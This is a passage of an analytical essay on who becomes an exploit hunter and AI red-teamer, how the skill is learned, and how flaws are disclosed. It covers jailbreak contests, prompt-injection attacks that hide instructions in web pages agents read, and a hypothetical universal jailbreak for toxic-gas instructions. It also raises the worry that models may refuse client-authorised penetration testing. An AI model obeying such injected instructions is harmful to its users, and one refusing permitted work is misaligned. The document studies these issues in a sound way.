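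Harassment did differ by sex. Katcher and colleagues combined four serious forms of it (violence, stereotyping, sexual advances and the publication of private information) into a score from 0 to 12. Women averaged 3.2 and men 2.8. After adjusting for experience, the researchers estimated women's scores at about 1.2 times men's. The published confidence interval, 1.6 to 3.0, doesn't contain that estimate, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The simple averages suggest a real but modest gap. In written answers, 14 percent of the women described a bad experience connected with their identity, compared with 6 percent of the men.

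More surprisingly, respondents who had learned to program at school were more confident than others of their ability to find flaws, but they felt less safe in the community, and their harassment scores were about 1.6 times as high. Katcher and colleagues suspect that the places where young people first learn these skills are part of the problem.

Both studies could reach only people who had entered the field and mostly stayed, so they probably make it look more welcoming than it is. The survey also covered all of cybersecurity, including many people who never hunt for flaws. Fulton and colleagues plausibly argue that a narrow group of hunters will have blind spots, but neither study compared the flaws that different groups find.

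### Prizes for breaking AI

People who attack AI models can win recognition in several of the same ways as hackers. A few have built large followings on social media. The best known, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, posts jailbreaks of new models soon after release, often on the same day. Academic researchers need published papers, and a doctoral student whose attack succeeds more often than the previous one has a result that is easy to explain and claim credit for.

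Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. In September 2024 it opened the Arena, an online platform where members of the public compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that contestants in the first competition often beat openly available Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants usually broke them within about a day.

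The most successful contestant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. The contest found someone whom security companies would probably have missed with a job advertisement, which is what defenders of meritocracy say contests do. One contestant's success doesn't show that the Arena was equally open to everyone. Its community grew to about 15,000 people, counted by membership of its Discord channel.

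Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest competition so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. The targets this time were agents, AI systems that browse the web and take actions for a user. Contestants hide instructions in something the agent will come across during its task, such as a web page or a forum post, and try to make the agent follow them instead. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. The attacks take place in simulated environments, and the public contest uses only models that still have their safeguards.

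The rules also require a human to direct each AI agent in the contest. Gray Swan bans participants from this competition and later ones if they are caught ignoring an agent that is doing things it shouldn't. So there is always a person who can be held responsible for what an agent does, and who presumably also gets credit for it.

Besides prize money, contestants can earn training certificates to show to employers, and Gray Swan invites the top performers to work on real testing jobs. It also runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes with unprotected models, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Testers trusted to work there get access to more dangerous systems but can't boast about what they find.

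Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could probably become competent without years of experience. His company needs contestants, which gives him a reason to say this. He also said that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

### Does status steer the search?

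Hackers admire surprise, bounty programmes pay the first finder, and contests need a result that a judge can score. These incentives favour breaks that are surprising, clearly one person's work and quick to demonstrate, such as hijacking an agent. It would be harder to demonstrate that an assistant gives slightly worse medical advice to people who write poor English. Someone would have to collect hundreds of answers, get doctors to grade them and defend a small difference in the averages. The result would surprise nobody, and a dozen people might share the credit. If testers pursue status, they will report many hijacked agents and rarely investigate the medical advice.

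The Arena's history offers some support. In 2024 a newcomer could hope to break a model in an evening. Fredrikson says that as breaks became harder, Gray Swan had to work hard to keep the community from shrinking. People may have lost interest once success stopped coming quickly, or they may have lacked the skills to attack an agent, and his account fits both explanations.

A more serious objection is that many hunters don't seem to be after status. Seven of the people Fulton and colleagues interviewed said interest in the subject drew them to it, while one mentioned money. One interviewee was attracted by the mystery. Another started in middle school by writing cheats for video games because she was bad at playing them. Coleman told the Harvard Gazette that underground hackers used to break into systems for the intellectual thrill, at a time when books and universities taught little about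 security. Some hunters may leave out vanity when they explain themselves to a researcher, but probably not all of them do.

Hackers can also discourage one another from seeking fame. Anonymous, the loose collective known for attacks on governments and companies, expected its members to keep their egos out of its work. According to Coleman, other members soon rebuked anyone who sought personal attention.

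I don't think curiosity helps the dull failures much, though.

Testers who hunt for the pleasure of solving puzzles will avoid tedious ones just as surely as those who hunt for applause. Concern for other people is a more promising motive, since a tester who worries about patients has a reason to grade hundreds of answers. Coleman quotes a free-software developer who sometimes wrote programs only because he saw that others needed them, even on an unfamiliar platform and in Spanish, which he didn't know well. He said he learned most when he dealt directly with the people who would use them.

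Communities can also respect people for dull work. Among the programmers Coleman studied, someone who was told to read the manual (RTFM) when none existed could win substantial respect by writing one. Even so, the prospect of respect didn't attract enough people, and many developers complained that free software lacked good documentation because their colleagues preferred to write code for themselves.

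None of these studies compared what hunters search for with what their peers admire, so the case for a bias is stronger for the findings that become famous than for the daily work behind them. A penetration tester may spend all week on the routine checks that Happe and Cito's interviewees described, then give a talk about the one clever break. A contest organiser could test the argument fairly easily by offering the same money and public ranking for carefully measuring an unsurprising failure as for a clever break, and seeing how many people enter.

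## How the skill is learned and passed on

Exploit hunters can only find flaws they know how to look for. They learn some of this from reading, but much of the knowledge is tacit, and they pick it up from people who already have it. One of the clearest studies of how tacit knowledge is passed on looks at work on a laser.

### Why instructions aren't enough

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser, and laboratories elsewhere tried to build their own. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although there were plenty of them. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already knew how, or had taken on someone who did. One visit often wasn't enough, and the visitors had to telephone or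 go back.

In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains one reason a laser could fail. The wire between a big capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. Anyone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode, but someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, leaving the wire too long for the laser to work.

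The people with working lasers couldn't have written down what was missing, because they didn't know which details mattered. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. Another laboratory gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one group of learners found impossible, but an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

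Some scientists also withheld information by answering a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. The laboratory most willing to help was well ahead of the other British laboratories and had the least to fear from them.

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger gave a general account of this kind of learning in their 1991 book *Situated Learning*. Newcomers join a group that does the work and begin with small but real tasks, as apprentice tailors sew hems before they cut cloth. They take on harder tasks as they improve, until they are full members. This works only if they can see what the experienced people do. In one of the book's examples, apprentice butchers in a supermarket spent their days at a wrapping station, where they couldn't watch the journeymen cut meat.

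### Hacking as a craft

Hackers learn in much the same way, according to the sociologist Kevin Steinmetz, who observed and interviewed a group of them in Texas for *Craft(y)ness*. K-State Today's *Criminologist 'hacks' the hacker, explores meaning of hacking* (2015) lists eight features that he thought hacking shared with craftwork, including an emphasis on skill, guild-like learning and more interest in the process than in the result. He doubted that people who break into systems only for personal gain are fully hackers. Steinmetz's *Becoming a Hacker* (2015) adds that no single act makes somebody a hacker, because hackers develop over time.

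Some American military teams have turned the guild into a formal system. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, by Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, sorts people who look for flaws into apprentices, journeymen and masters. An apprentice can run existing tools, mainly fuzzers, which feed a program many strange inputs to see whether it crashes. A journeyman can also alter a program so that the tools work on it, and a master can build new tools. People at each level coach those below.

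Teams often put everybody on one program at a time and pair novices with experts, hoping the novices will learn from them. Nosco and colleagues thought this wasted the experts' time. They had apprentices try many programs instead, give up quickly when they got stuck, and pass their notes to a journeyman. Two teams tried both arrangements over two weeks. The teams were better at choosing what to work on under the new arrangement, and it made people more confident. Two weeks is too short to show whether it also turns apprentices into journeymen faster.

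### Same steps, different results

In a study published in 2018, Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people to learn what skilled hackers have that others lack. Some were software testers, who check a company's programs before release and, unlike penetration testers, mostly do work unrelated to security. The others were hackers, who look for flaws in programs after release. The interviewers used cognitive task analysis, taking people through a job step by step and asking how they make each decision.

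Both groups turned out to follow the same six steps. For a clinic's booking website, they would go roughly like this:

1. Gather information, such as what software the site uses and which flaws people have already reported in it.
2. Learn how the site works by using it and reading any documentation.
3. List the places where an outsider can put something in, such as a search box or an upload button.
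4. Try many different inputs in those places, by hand or with a tool.
5. Decide whether an odd reaction is a flaw that somebody could exploit.
6. Write a report that lets the developers fix it.

The hackers got different results mainly because they had met a wider range of flaws, through exercises, other hackers and published reports. A tester who works on one company's product mostly sees that product's flaws. This difference matters most at the fifth step, where two people may see the same odd error message but only one remembers reading about a break-in that began with it.

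People's knowledge of the underlying system, access to its developers, and motivation also influenced the search. But Votipka (2020), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, concludes that exposure to many kinds of flaw is essential. The evidence is people's own accounts of how they work, rather than a count of what each group found in the same program.

### Where testers look first

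The twelve professionals whom Happe and Cito interviewed said they test web applications by working through a checklist and also exploring by intuition. They attributed the intuition to experience, although one said it felt like "some organ that tingles". One looked for flaws he had "seen and exploited before", and another looked for mistakes he remembered making as a programmer. Some recognised a system from a contest and already knew how to attack it. Testers who read about a new exploit might also look for it in their next job.

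They also suspected some features and technologies more than others. Several distrusted upload buttons, and one said he was always happy to find an application used PHP, a programming language with a poor reputation for security.

Happe and Cito warn that testers may keep finding flaws in the areas they concentrate on while overlooking many elsewhere. A discovery draws attention to an area, which leads to more discoveries there. Hackers write up what they find, and beginners who learn from the write-ups look in the same places. If this is right, published examples largely determine what the next generation will find.

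Testers have some protection against this. They look for any behaviour they didn't expect, which can lead them to a kind of flaw they've never seen. But they need some idea of what the system should do before anything can surprise them. They also use checklists to cover places they would skip if they relied on intuition, though the people who write checklists mostly know about the same published flaws.

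The set of attacks that learners are taught can be out of date as well as narrow. Teachers still use injection attacks, in which an attacker slips commands into an ordinary input field, as examples. Web testers told Happe and Cito that these attacks were common ten years earlier but had become rare because modern programming frameworks block them automatically.

### From the first write-up to the first job

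Beginners usually start with write-ups, in which hackers explain how they found and exploited a flaw, and then move on to practice contests, mostly capture-the-flag. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) explains that a contest challenge is often a flaw that somebody found in a real product and rebuilt in a safe setting so that others could learn the trick. Players who get stuck ask for help in chat groups, wait for the write-up or message the challenge's author. Those who solve the challenge by hand learn to recognise a class of similar bugs that they will meet again in other products.

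Happe and Cito's interviewees agreed that a contest was an efficient way to learn about a single flaw. But specialists in industrial control systems, which run sites such as power plants, found contests shallow. Power plants are expensive, and few people get to practise breaking into one.

A mentor can pass on what the write-ups leave out, but not everybody finds one. *Care and the Construction of Hacker Identities, Communities, and Society*, based partly on 19 months in a hackerspace (a shared workshop for hobbyists), describes how people become hackers by looking after the community as well as through technical skill. It also finds that the hackerspace movement unintentionally excludes people. If much of the skill passes from person to person, those people also miss part of the training.

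The beginner then reports a flaw to a company, perhaps through a bug bounty, and learns whether professionals think it is real. A first job often follows a fairly conventional education. Nine of Happe and Cito's twelve interviewees had a bachelor's degree in computing or a related field, and all nine had gone on to a master's. The interviewees recommended two or three years of ordinary IT work before moving into security. None thought they could stop learning after that, and their most common source of news was Twitter.

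### A shorter apprenticeship for AI

People can start attacking AI models much sooner. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, one of whom was in high school and had already made a red-teaming dataset. Another entered a competition in 2024 and expanded the work into larger research projects. The most experienced had been red teaming for only about two years.

A jailbreak is also far easier to copy than a laser. It is usually text, so a beginner can find one in a chat group, paste it in and see it work within a minute. But the beginner doesn't learn why it works, and its author may not know either, much like the scientist with four theories. When the developer updates the model and the prompt stops working, as happened to many of the early jailbreakers, someone who only copied it has to start again.

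Secrecy makes it harder to learn from the best examples, because testers who have signed non-disclosure agreements with AI companies can't write up what they saw. Newcomers outside these companies can't observe this work, so they learn from public jailbreaks and contests, which probably over-represent attacks on publicly available chatbots.

Companies have begun to offer more formal training. OffSec's *Advanced AI Red Teaming* is a course for security professionals that starts at $1,749, takes 50 to 100 hours and ends with a 24-hour practical exam. Hack The Box announced a rival certificate in April 2026, in *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE*, and says thousands of people have taken its AI red-team training. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101* is a video series for engineers and business leaders as well as security experts.

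In *OSCP to OSAI* (2026), OffSec tells holders of its penetration-testing certificate that they already have the mindset needed for AI red teaming. OffSec has a course to sell them, though it may well be right about attacks, which are what these courses advertise. Graduates will have seen many ways to break into an AI system, but nothing in the advertisements suggests they will have seen many cases of a model doing harm when nobody was attacking it.

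### When AI does the beginner's work

Macaulay and colleagues, who run a university's contest programme, report that AI now solves most easy and medium challenges in three of the main categories. Before one contest for beginners, the organisers told them that no AI policy was needed because language models weren't much help. Macaulay and colleagues later built an agent as an experiment, and it solved twenty of the challenges in under ten minutes. At another event, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. One of the three that AI did not solve required players to trick the organisers in person.

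This can stop people learning. One experienced player had planned to learn cryptography but never bothered after finding that the model could do it all. At an event for younger players, the organisers supplied a model that would explain concepts but wouldn't solve challenges. Many teams tried to make it solve the challenge anyway, failed, and lost interest instead of trying it themselves.

AI can also help a beginner persist. An occasional player was stuck on a challenge that accepted only printable characters, and would probably have given up if an AI assistant hadn't explained what this kind of restriction was called and suggested an approach, without giving the answer. Macaulay and colleagues interviewed only three people and rely heavily on their own experience, so these stories are examples of what can happen and don't establish how often it does.

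Other research suggests that how much beginners learn from AI depends largely on what they ask it for. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that contestants who knew little about security or AI went "answer shopping", generating one answer after another in the hope that one would work. Novices who asked for explanations and kept trying could learn from the same tools. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that AI agents helped novices get started by giving them a structured way into the problem. *To Play or Not to Play* (2026), which looks back on a team's twenty years of contests, however, predicts that richer teams will win by spending more, and that poorer ones will turn to AI to keep up and learn much less.

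AI first takes over the tasks that apprentices used to practise on. Nosco and colleagues had their apprentices run standard tools on many programs, and an AI agent can now do much of that. An AI assistant also does not necessarily show beginners a wider range of examples. Macaulay and colleagues point out that models are best at the most common types of challenge because people have written so many accounts of those challenges. A beginner who relies on a model may therefore be learning from the same published examples as everybody else.

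### What lasts, and who else can join

When injection attacks became rare, several of the web testers in Happe and Cito's study considered moving to another speciality. But they still spent most of their time checking whether one user can get at another user's data, a problem that has persisted. They ask the client for an account in each user group, log in with one, and try to reach what belongs to the others. The techniques change, but nearly every application with more than one kind of user needs this check.

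AI testers probably have similar skills that will outlast any particular jailbreak. One is checking whether an apparent success is real, as some early jailbreakers did by planting their own hidden instructions. Another is knowing what counts as harm, such as which dose of a medicine is dangerous for a child. That knowledge still applies when a new version of a model stops a jailbreak from working.

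This is a good argument for bringing in clinicians, child-safety workers and other specialists, whom AI red teams often lack. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most red-teamers employed by companies know little about language, culture, history, law or ethics. Only one of the 17 people in the study by Ren and colleagues took part as a domain expert, in risk and crisis management.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists at least nine works in which researchers brought in domain experts. In some, the experts wrote the prompts, and in others they judged the answers.

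Whether such specialists need a hacker's training first depends on the failure they are looking for. A paediatrician who wants to know how a chatbot advises worried parents can ask what parents ask and read the replies, without having to get around any safeguards. A child-safety worker who wants to know whether an abuser could talk a chatbot into helping him needs somebody who can get past its refusals. That could be a colleague, while the specialist chooses the scenario and judges the result. The colleague doesn't always have to be a hacker, since the lawyer mentioned earlier did so well on Gray Swan's original Arena.

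Specialists would still need to see many examples of how models fail. The testers in Votipka and colleagues' study followed the same steps as the hackers but had seen fewer kinds of flaw, and a doctor new to AI would be at the same disadvantage. A doctor may not think to insist on a wrong diagnosis three times to see whether the model gives in. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving red-teamers libraries of scenarios and prompts that assign them a role to play. These would help newcomers start quickly, but if experienced red-teamers write all the scenarios, the doctors will learn to look for the failures that red-teamers already know about.

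## Who is told about a flaw, and when

Exploit hunters learn much of what they know from write-ups published by other hunters, who could have told only the product's maker, or nobody. That choice matters a great deal to the product's users, who have no say in it and rarely know that somebody has found a way to break the product.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

Under secrecy, the people who know about a flaw keep it within a small group, such as the maker's staff or a circle of hackers, so any other attacker has to find it before using it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they argue against relying on secrecy because silence leaves the flaw in place for somebody else to find. Auguste Kerckhoffs made a related point about military codes in 1883, writing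 that a good system should cause its owners no trouble even if the enemy stole it. Only the key, which the owners can easily change, should need protecting.

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw in detail without waiting for the maker to fix it. People who run the product can then protect themselves immediately, for instance by switching off the faulty feature, and public embarrassment gives the maker a reason to hurry. But attackers read the same announcement, and some will use an exploit they could not have written themselves.

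Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker about a flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. If all goes well, users have the fix before most attackers hear of the flaw, and the public still learns about it. Its weakness is that it depends on the maker. Users unknowingly run a flawed product during the delay, and a maker that doesn't want to spend money on repairs can ask for more time.

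### Bugtraq

In the early 1990s the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University collected reports of flaws and issued advisories about them. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes the advisories as vague, because an intermediary processed each report first and might remove details. On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post flaws or read about them. He said in his welcome message that the list was not about breaking into systems but about "defining, recognizing, and preventing use of security holes and risks".

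The first message in the list's archive, from a hacker named Peter Shipley, discussed a recent CERT advisory. A mathematician at the University of Florida thanked Shipley for giving him exactly the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". People wrote in from NASA addresses as well as from hackers' own domains. According to USENIX (1999), the theory behind the list was that nobody can improve security without understanding the problems that exist.

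Even the best-known forum for full disclosure ended up with somebody deciding what the public should see. Chasin began moderating the list on 5 June 1995, blaming a "ridiculous amount of noise", and offered to stop if the traffic improved. Later, moderators also kept out credit card numbers and exploits with malicious programs hidden inside them.

Opponents said that Bugtraq armed attackers, and that publishing flaws to force companies to fix them amounted to extortion. A hunter who says "fix this or I'll publish it" is making a threat, but an extortionist wants to be paid for silence, and most of these hunters wanted a repair and public credit. The credit also helped some of them become respectable.

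The case of Microsoft shows why hackers thought threats were necessary. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access to Windows NT copy every user's scrambled password. Most of the security community considered this a flaw, but Microsoft denied that it was one and told customers to protect their administrator accounts. Hackers kept publishing flaws and tools, often with insults, and in 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority. Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers' campaign much of the credit, but it can't have been the only cause, since destructive worms had spread through Microsoft's software the year before.

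Better evidence comes from a 2010 analysis of software companies by Arora and colleagues. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, cites it as showing that disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches.

### Hackers who opposed publishing

Some of the fiercest opponents of Bugtraq's approach were hackers. According to Coleman and Goerzen's *Anti-security*, many hackers in the 1980s and 1990s belonged to exclusive crews whose members competed to find flaws and traded them for other people's discoveries. A flaw was worth trading only while few people knew about it. Once somebody published it, the software's maker might fix it, and until then any beginner could use it.

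They also disliked the people who published flaws. In *true hacker apostasy* (2002), on the Full Disclosure mailing list, one writer dismissed them as "whitehats with the delusion that they are hackers". Another agreed and added that most corporate penetration testers weren't hackers either. Others in the underground accused security consultants of using published flaws to frighten companies into hiring them.

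A more serious criticism came from inside the industry. Heiser (2001) reports a Black Hat conference keynote, "Script Kiddiez Suck", which argued that full disclosure had created armies of would-be hackers without making anybody safer. The speaker said that people looked for many flaws just so they could disclose them, and Heiser had noticed the same thing. If so, the credit hackers give for a clever break increases the number of exploits in circulation.

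Hall and colleagues would reply, correctly, that the flaw was there before anyone looked for it, but a flaw that nobody finds does no harm. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely attackers are to find the same flaw by themselves. Publishing creates a danger if nobody else would have found the flaw for years, but silence protects only criminals if they are already using it. Someone who has just found a flaw usually can't tell which is the case.

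### The settlement on deadlines

Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* concedes that full disclosure helps attackers but says that many companies would ignore security without the threat of it. A deadline keeps the threat while giving the maker a chance to act first. The finder reports the flaw privately and sets a date for publishing it. The maker confirms the problem and works on a repair, but the finder publishes on that date whether or not the repair is ready.

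CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days when it began in 2014. Hall and colleagues say that the right delay depends on the circumstances and that people still argue about it, but that security researchers widely agree on giving a private warning before publishing. Governments have also come to accept this practice. American civilian agencies must now have a policy for receiving reports, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software manufacturers.

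This settlement took decades and is still incomplete. Hall and colleagues note that terms of service often forbid people to examine a product for flaws, and that even some bug bounty programmes do too. Researchers who report a flaw in good faith still sometimes get a lawyer's letter.

### What a penetration tester owes the client

A penetration tester's contract settles most of these questions. The tester reports flaws to the client and tells nobody else unless the client agrees. In *Ethical Dilemmas and Dimensions in Penetration Testing*, Faily, McAlaney and Iacob interviewed eight professional testers in Britain about the duties that remain.

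One tester said that if you find flaws "you need to tell them about them immediately", because otherwise nobody would trust the security industry. Another stressed staying within the agreed scope, saying he was there to test a network, not to explore it for its own sake or read people's emails. Testers also felt obliged to explain their findings well enough for the client to fix the problems.

The testers said they rarely faced moral dilemmas, but Faily and colleagues found two in their accounts. One is a conflict between the company that pays for the test and the people who work there. The researchers used invented cases so that interviewees could discuss such problems without breaking confidentiality. In one, an investment bank wants to know whether its staff plug unauthorised USB sticks into their computers. It asks the testers to adapt criminal software to email out spreadsheets from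 any computer where somebody does. The test would deceive employees and identify those who broke the rule, some of whom may have broken it only to do their jobs. Some interviewees thought a company's security policy was enough to justify testing its staff. Others avoided any test based on deception, partly because it could damage their own careers.

The other dilemma is how much to plan. A tester can agree on every step beforehand, which prevents most ethical problems. But when the scope grows or the technology is new, the tester has to improvise and may have to make a difficult decision on the spot. Juniors learn to do this by shadowing senior colleagues, though Faily and colleagues point out that they can also pick up a senior's dubious habits this way.

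All eight testers held professional qualifications or the equivalent and were describing their own ethics to strangers, so they probably gave a flattering picture. They were more candid about clients, some of whom blamed them whenever a website went down. Faily and colleagues also warn that a client may buy a test only to get a certificate and then fix very little, while the tester takes the client's silence to mean that all is well.

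A contracted tester can't respond to such a client by publishing, as an independent hunter could. The contract may also leave other people exposed, because a flaw in a product the client bought from another company affects every other customer of that product, yet the report belongs to the client. AI testers who sign non-disclosure agreements are in a similar position, and flaws in AI models are especially likely to affect more than one company.

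### What changes when the flaw is in a model

A jailbreak developed against one company's model sometimes works on several others. Longpre and colleagues call this a universal flaw. They found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to their competitors, so whoever finds such a flaw has to notify each company separately.

It is also hard to tell when a developer has fixed a jailbreak. In ordinary software, a programmer can often correct the line of code that let an intruder in, and a tester can then confirm that the exploit no longer works. A language model has no such line to correct, so the developer can train it to refuse a particular request or add a filter, but a slightly different wording may still succeed, perhaps one time in fifty. Companies also change their models without telling users which version they have, so a tester whose jailbreak stops working may not know why.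 Coordinated disclosure gives the developer time to prepare a fix, but since that fix may never be complete, it isn't clear how long a tester should wait.

The evidence of a flaw can also be dangerous. When Schell's tiger team printed a password file, the owners could change the passwords. But if a model explains how to make a poison, the explanation stays accurate after the developer blocks the prompt, and anyone who attaches it to a report passes it on. Possessing sexual images of children as evidence may be a crime whatever the tester's intentions, even if the images are synthetic.

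Many people who find jailbreaks, including Pliny the Liberator, simply post them on social media, which is close to full disclosure. One likely reason is that such posts win respect. Longpre and colleagues suggest another reason, that even experienced researchers find it hard to work out where to send a report.

### Twelve ways to report an AI flaw

In a 2025 paper, *In-house evaluation is not enough*, Longpre and another group of colleagues called for better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. *FLARE-AI* uses that paper's broad definition of a flaw, which covers any condition or behaviour that allows an unwanted effect, with or without an attacker. It also examines what happens to people who try to report flaws.

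Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems belonging to AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), security bodies such as CERT, and public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine from AI developers and 14 academics. Most of the organisations were in North America or Europe.

Only three of the 12 systems (Anthropic's form, CERT's and the AI Incident Database's) let people report anonymously. Anonymity matters to testers who may have broken a company's terms of service to find a flaw, but it makes it harder for the company to ask them questions. Nine systems offered a way to make a report public, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on what to do about sexual images of children.

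OpenAI's form for security flaws had seven fields, while one run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, had 53. People reporting flaws wanted short forms, but recipients wanted detail, since a developer trying to reproduce a failure needs to know which version of the model was involved and whether the person reached it through a website or another company's product. Most forms asked for the model's name but for neither of these details. Almost none asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to deal with first.

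Longpre and colleagues responded by building a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI. A person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the ordinary process stops and the system directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or send it simultaneously to any combination of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

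FLARE-AI doesn't keep copies of reports by default, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes in the form. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or gets flaws fixed sooner. It lets people report a flaw to three companies at once, but each company can still ignore the report.

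### Legal protection in late 2026

A tester willing to report a flaw may still worry about being sued or prosecuted for finding it. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026), Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty company HackerOne says the department's wording doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Somebody who checks whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, for example, may not be doing security research. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so a company can still sue a tester or close her account.

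Copyright law is another possible obstacle, because it forbids people to bypass the technical locks on protected works. The U.S. Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. One already covers good-faith security research, and the office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes it among those that people have asked to keep. In October 2024, however, the office refused to add an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The office issued a notice of proposed rules for the next round on 28 October 2026, and exemptions renewed in that round would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

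The new state laws on AI don't fill the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills from seven states. Four of the bills have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. All ten regulate large AI developers. None makes researchers liable for anything, but none contains a safe harbour, which is a promise that people who follow certain rules won't face legal action.

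Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, worries that several of the laws and bills could indirectly hinder penetration testers who use AI. These measures make developers plan for the risk that a model will carry out a cyberattack. A cautious developer might respond by making its model refuse anything that looks like hacking, even when the user has a client's permission. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and acknowledges that the bills concern catastrophes, such as those causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Connecticut's law handles the problem best, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes tests the client has approved.

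In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to independent researchers.

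HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support the researcher if someone else does. It is voluntary, so testers have to check whether a company has adopted it. Under Anthropic's own policy, people who report security vulnerabilities may do only what is needed to prove that the flaw exists, and may not tell anyone else about it without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI selects and commissions a network of outside testers.

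Arrangements like OpenAI's protect people the company already knows. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker said that researchers from less elite backgrounds fear losing their accounts, and perhaps their chance of a later job at the company. A well-known professor can probably call someone at the company before testing a model, but a student in another country usually can't and may choose a safer topic.

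### One attack, three companies

Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to phrase requests that gets chatbots from three companies, A, B and C, to explain how to make a toxic gas. All three companies' terms of use forbid her from trying to get around their safeguards. C has published its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so thousands of people run their own copies.

If she tells nobody, she keeps her accounts and avoids any legal risk. The companies avoid embarrassment, but they can't repair a flaw they don't know about. The public is exposed to anyone else who finds the same phrasing, and many people are looking for such attacks. A contract can also impose secrecy. If she had found the attack while testing for A under a non-disclosure agreement, A could protect its own model while B and C remained open to attack. A might want to warn its competitors but hesitate because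 of competition law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to stop that law from deterring companies that want to work together on AI security risks.

If she posts the prompt online, she gets immediate credit, other testers can check her claim, and all three companies hear about it on the same day, but so does anybody who wants to make the gas. The strongest argument for full disclosure on Bugtraq was that administrators could use the information to defend their own systems. Here the potential victims may never have used a chatbot, and they can't use the prompt to protect themselves. Only the companies and people who run copies of C's model can act on it. Full disclosure would be easier to defend if the attack hijacked AI agents through text on web pages, because people could stop their agents from browsing until a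 fix arrived.

Most security researchers would advise her to coordinate. She could send the same report to all three companies on the same day, perhaps through FLARE-AI, with the same deadline. She should include the prompt, but only as much of the instructions for making the gas as the companies need to recognise the problem. She would be taking a risk, because any company that didn't accept anonymous reports would learn her name and that she had broken its terms.

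Imagine that A adds a filter within a week, which protects its users fairly well. B replies that this kind of jailbreak is outside its bounty's scope, which is plausible given how widely AI companies' policies differ. C trains a safer version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, which remain as vulnerable as before. By the deadline, B has done nothing. Publishing the prompt would put pressure on B but endanger the public, while repeatedly extending the deadline would show B that it can ignore the student.

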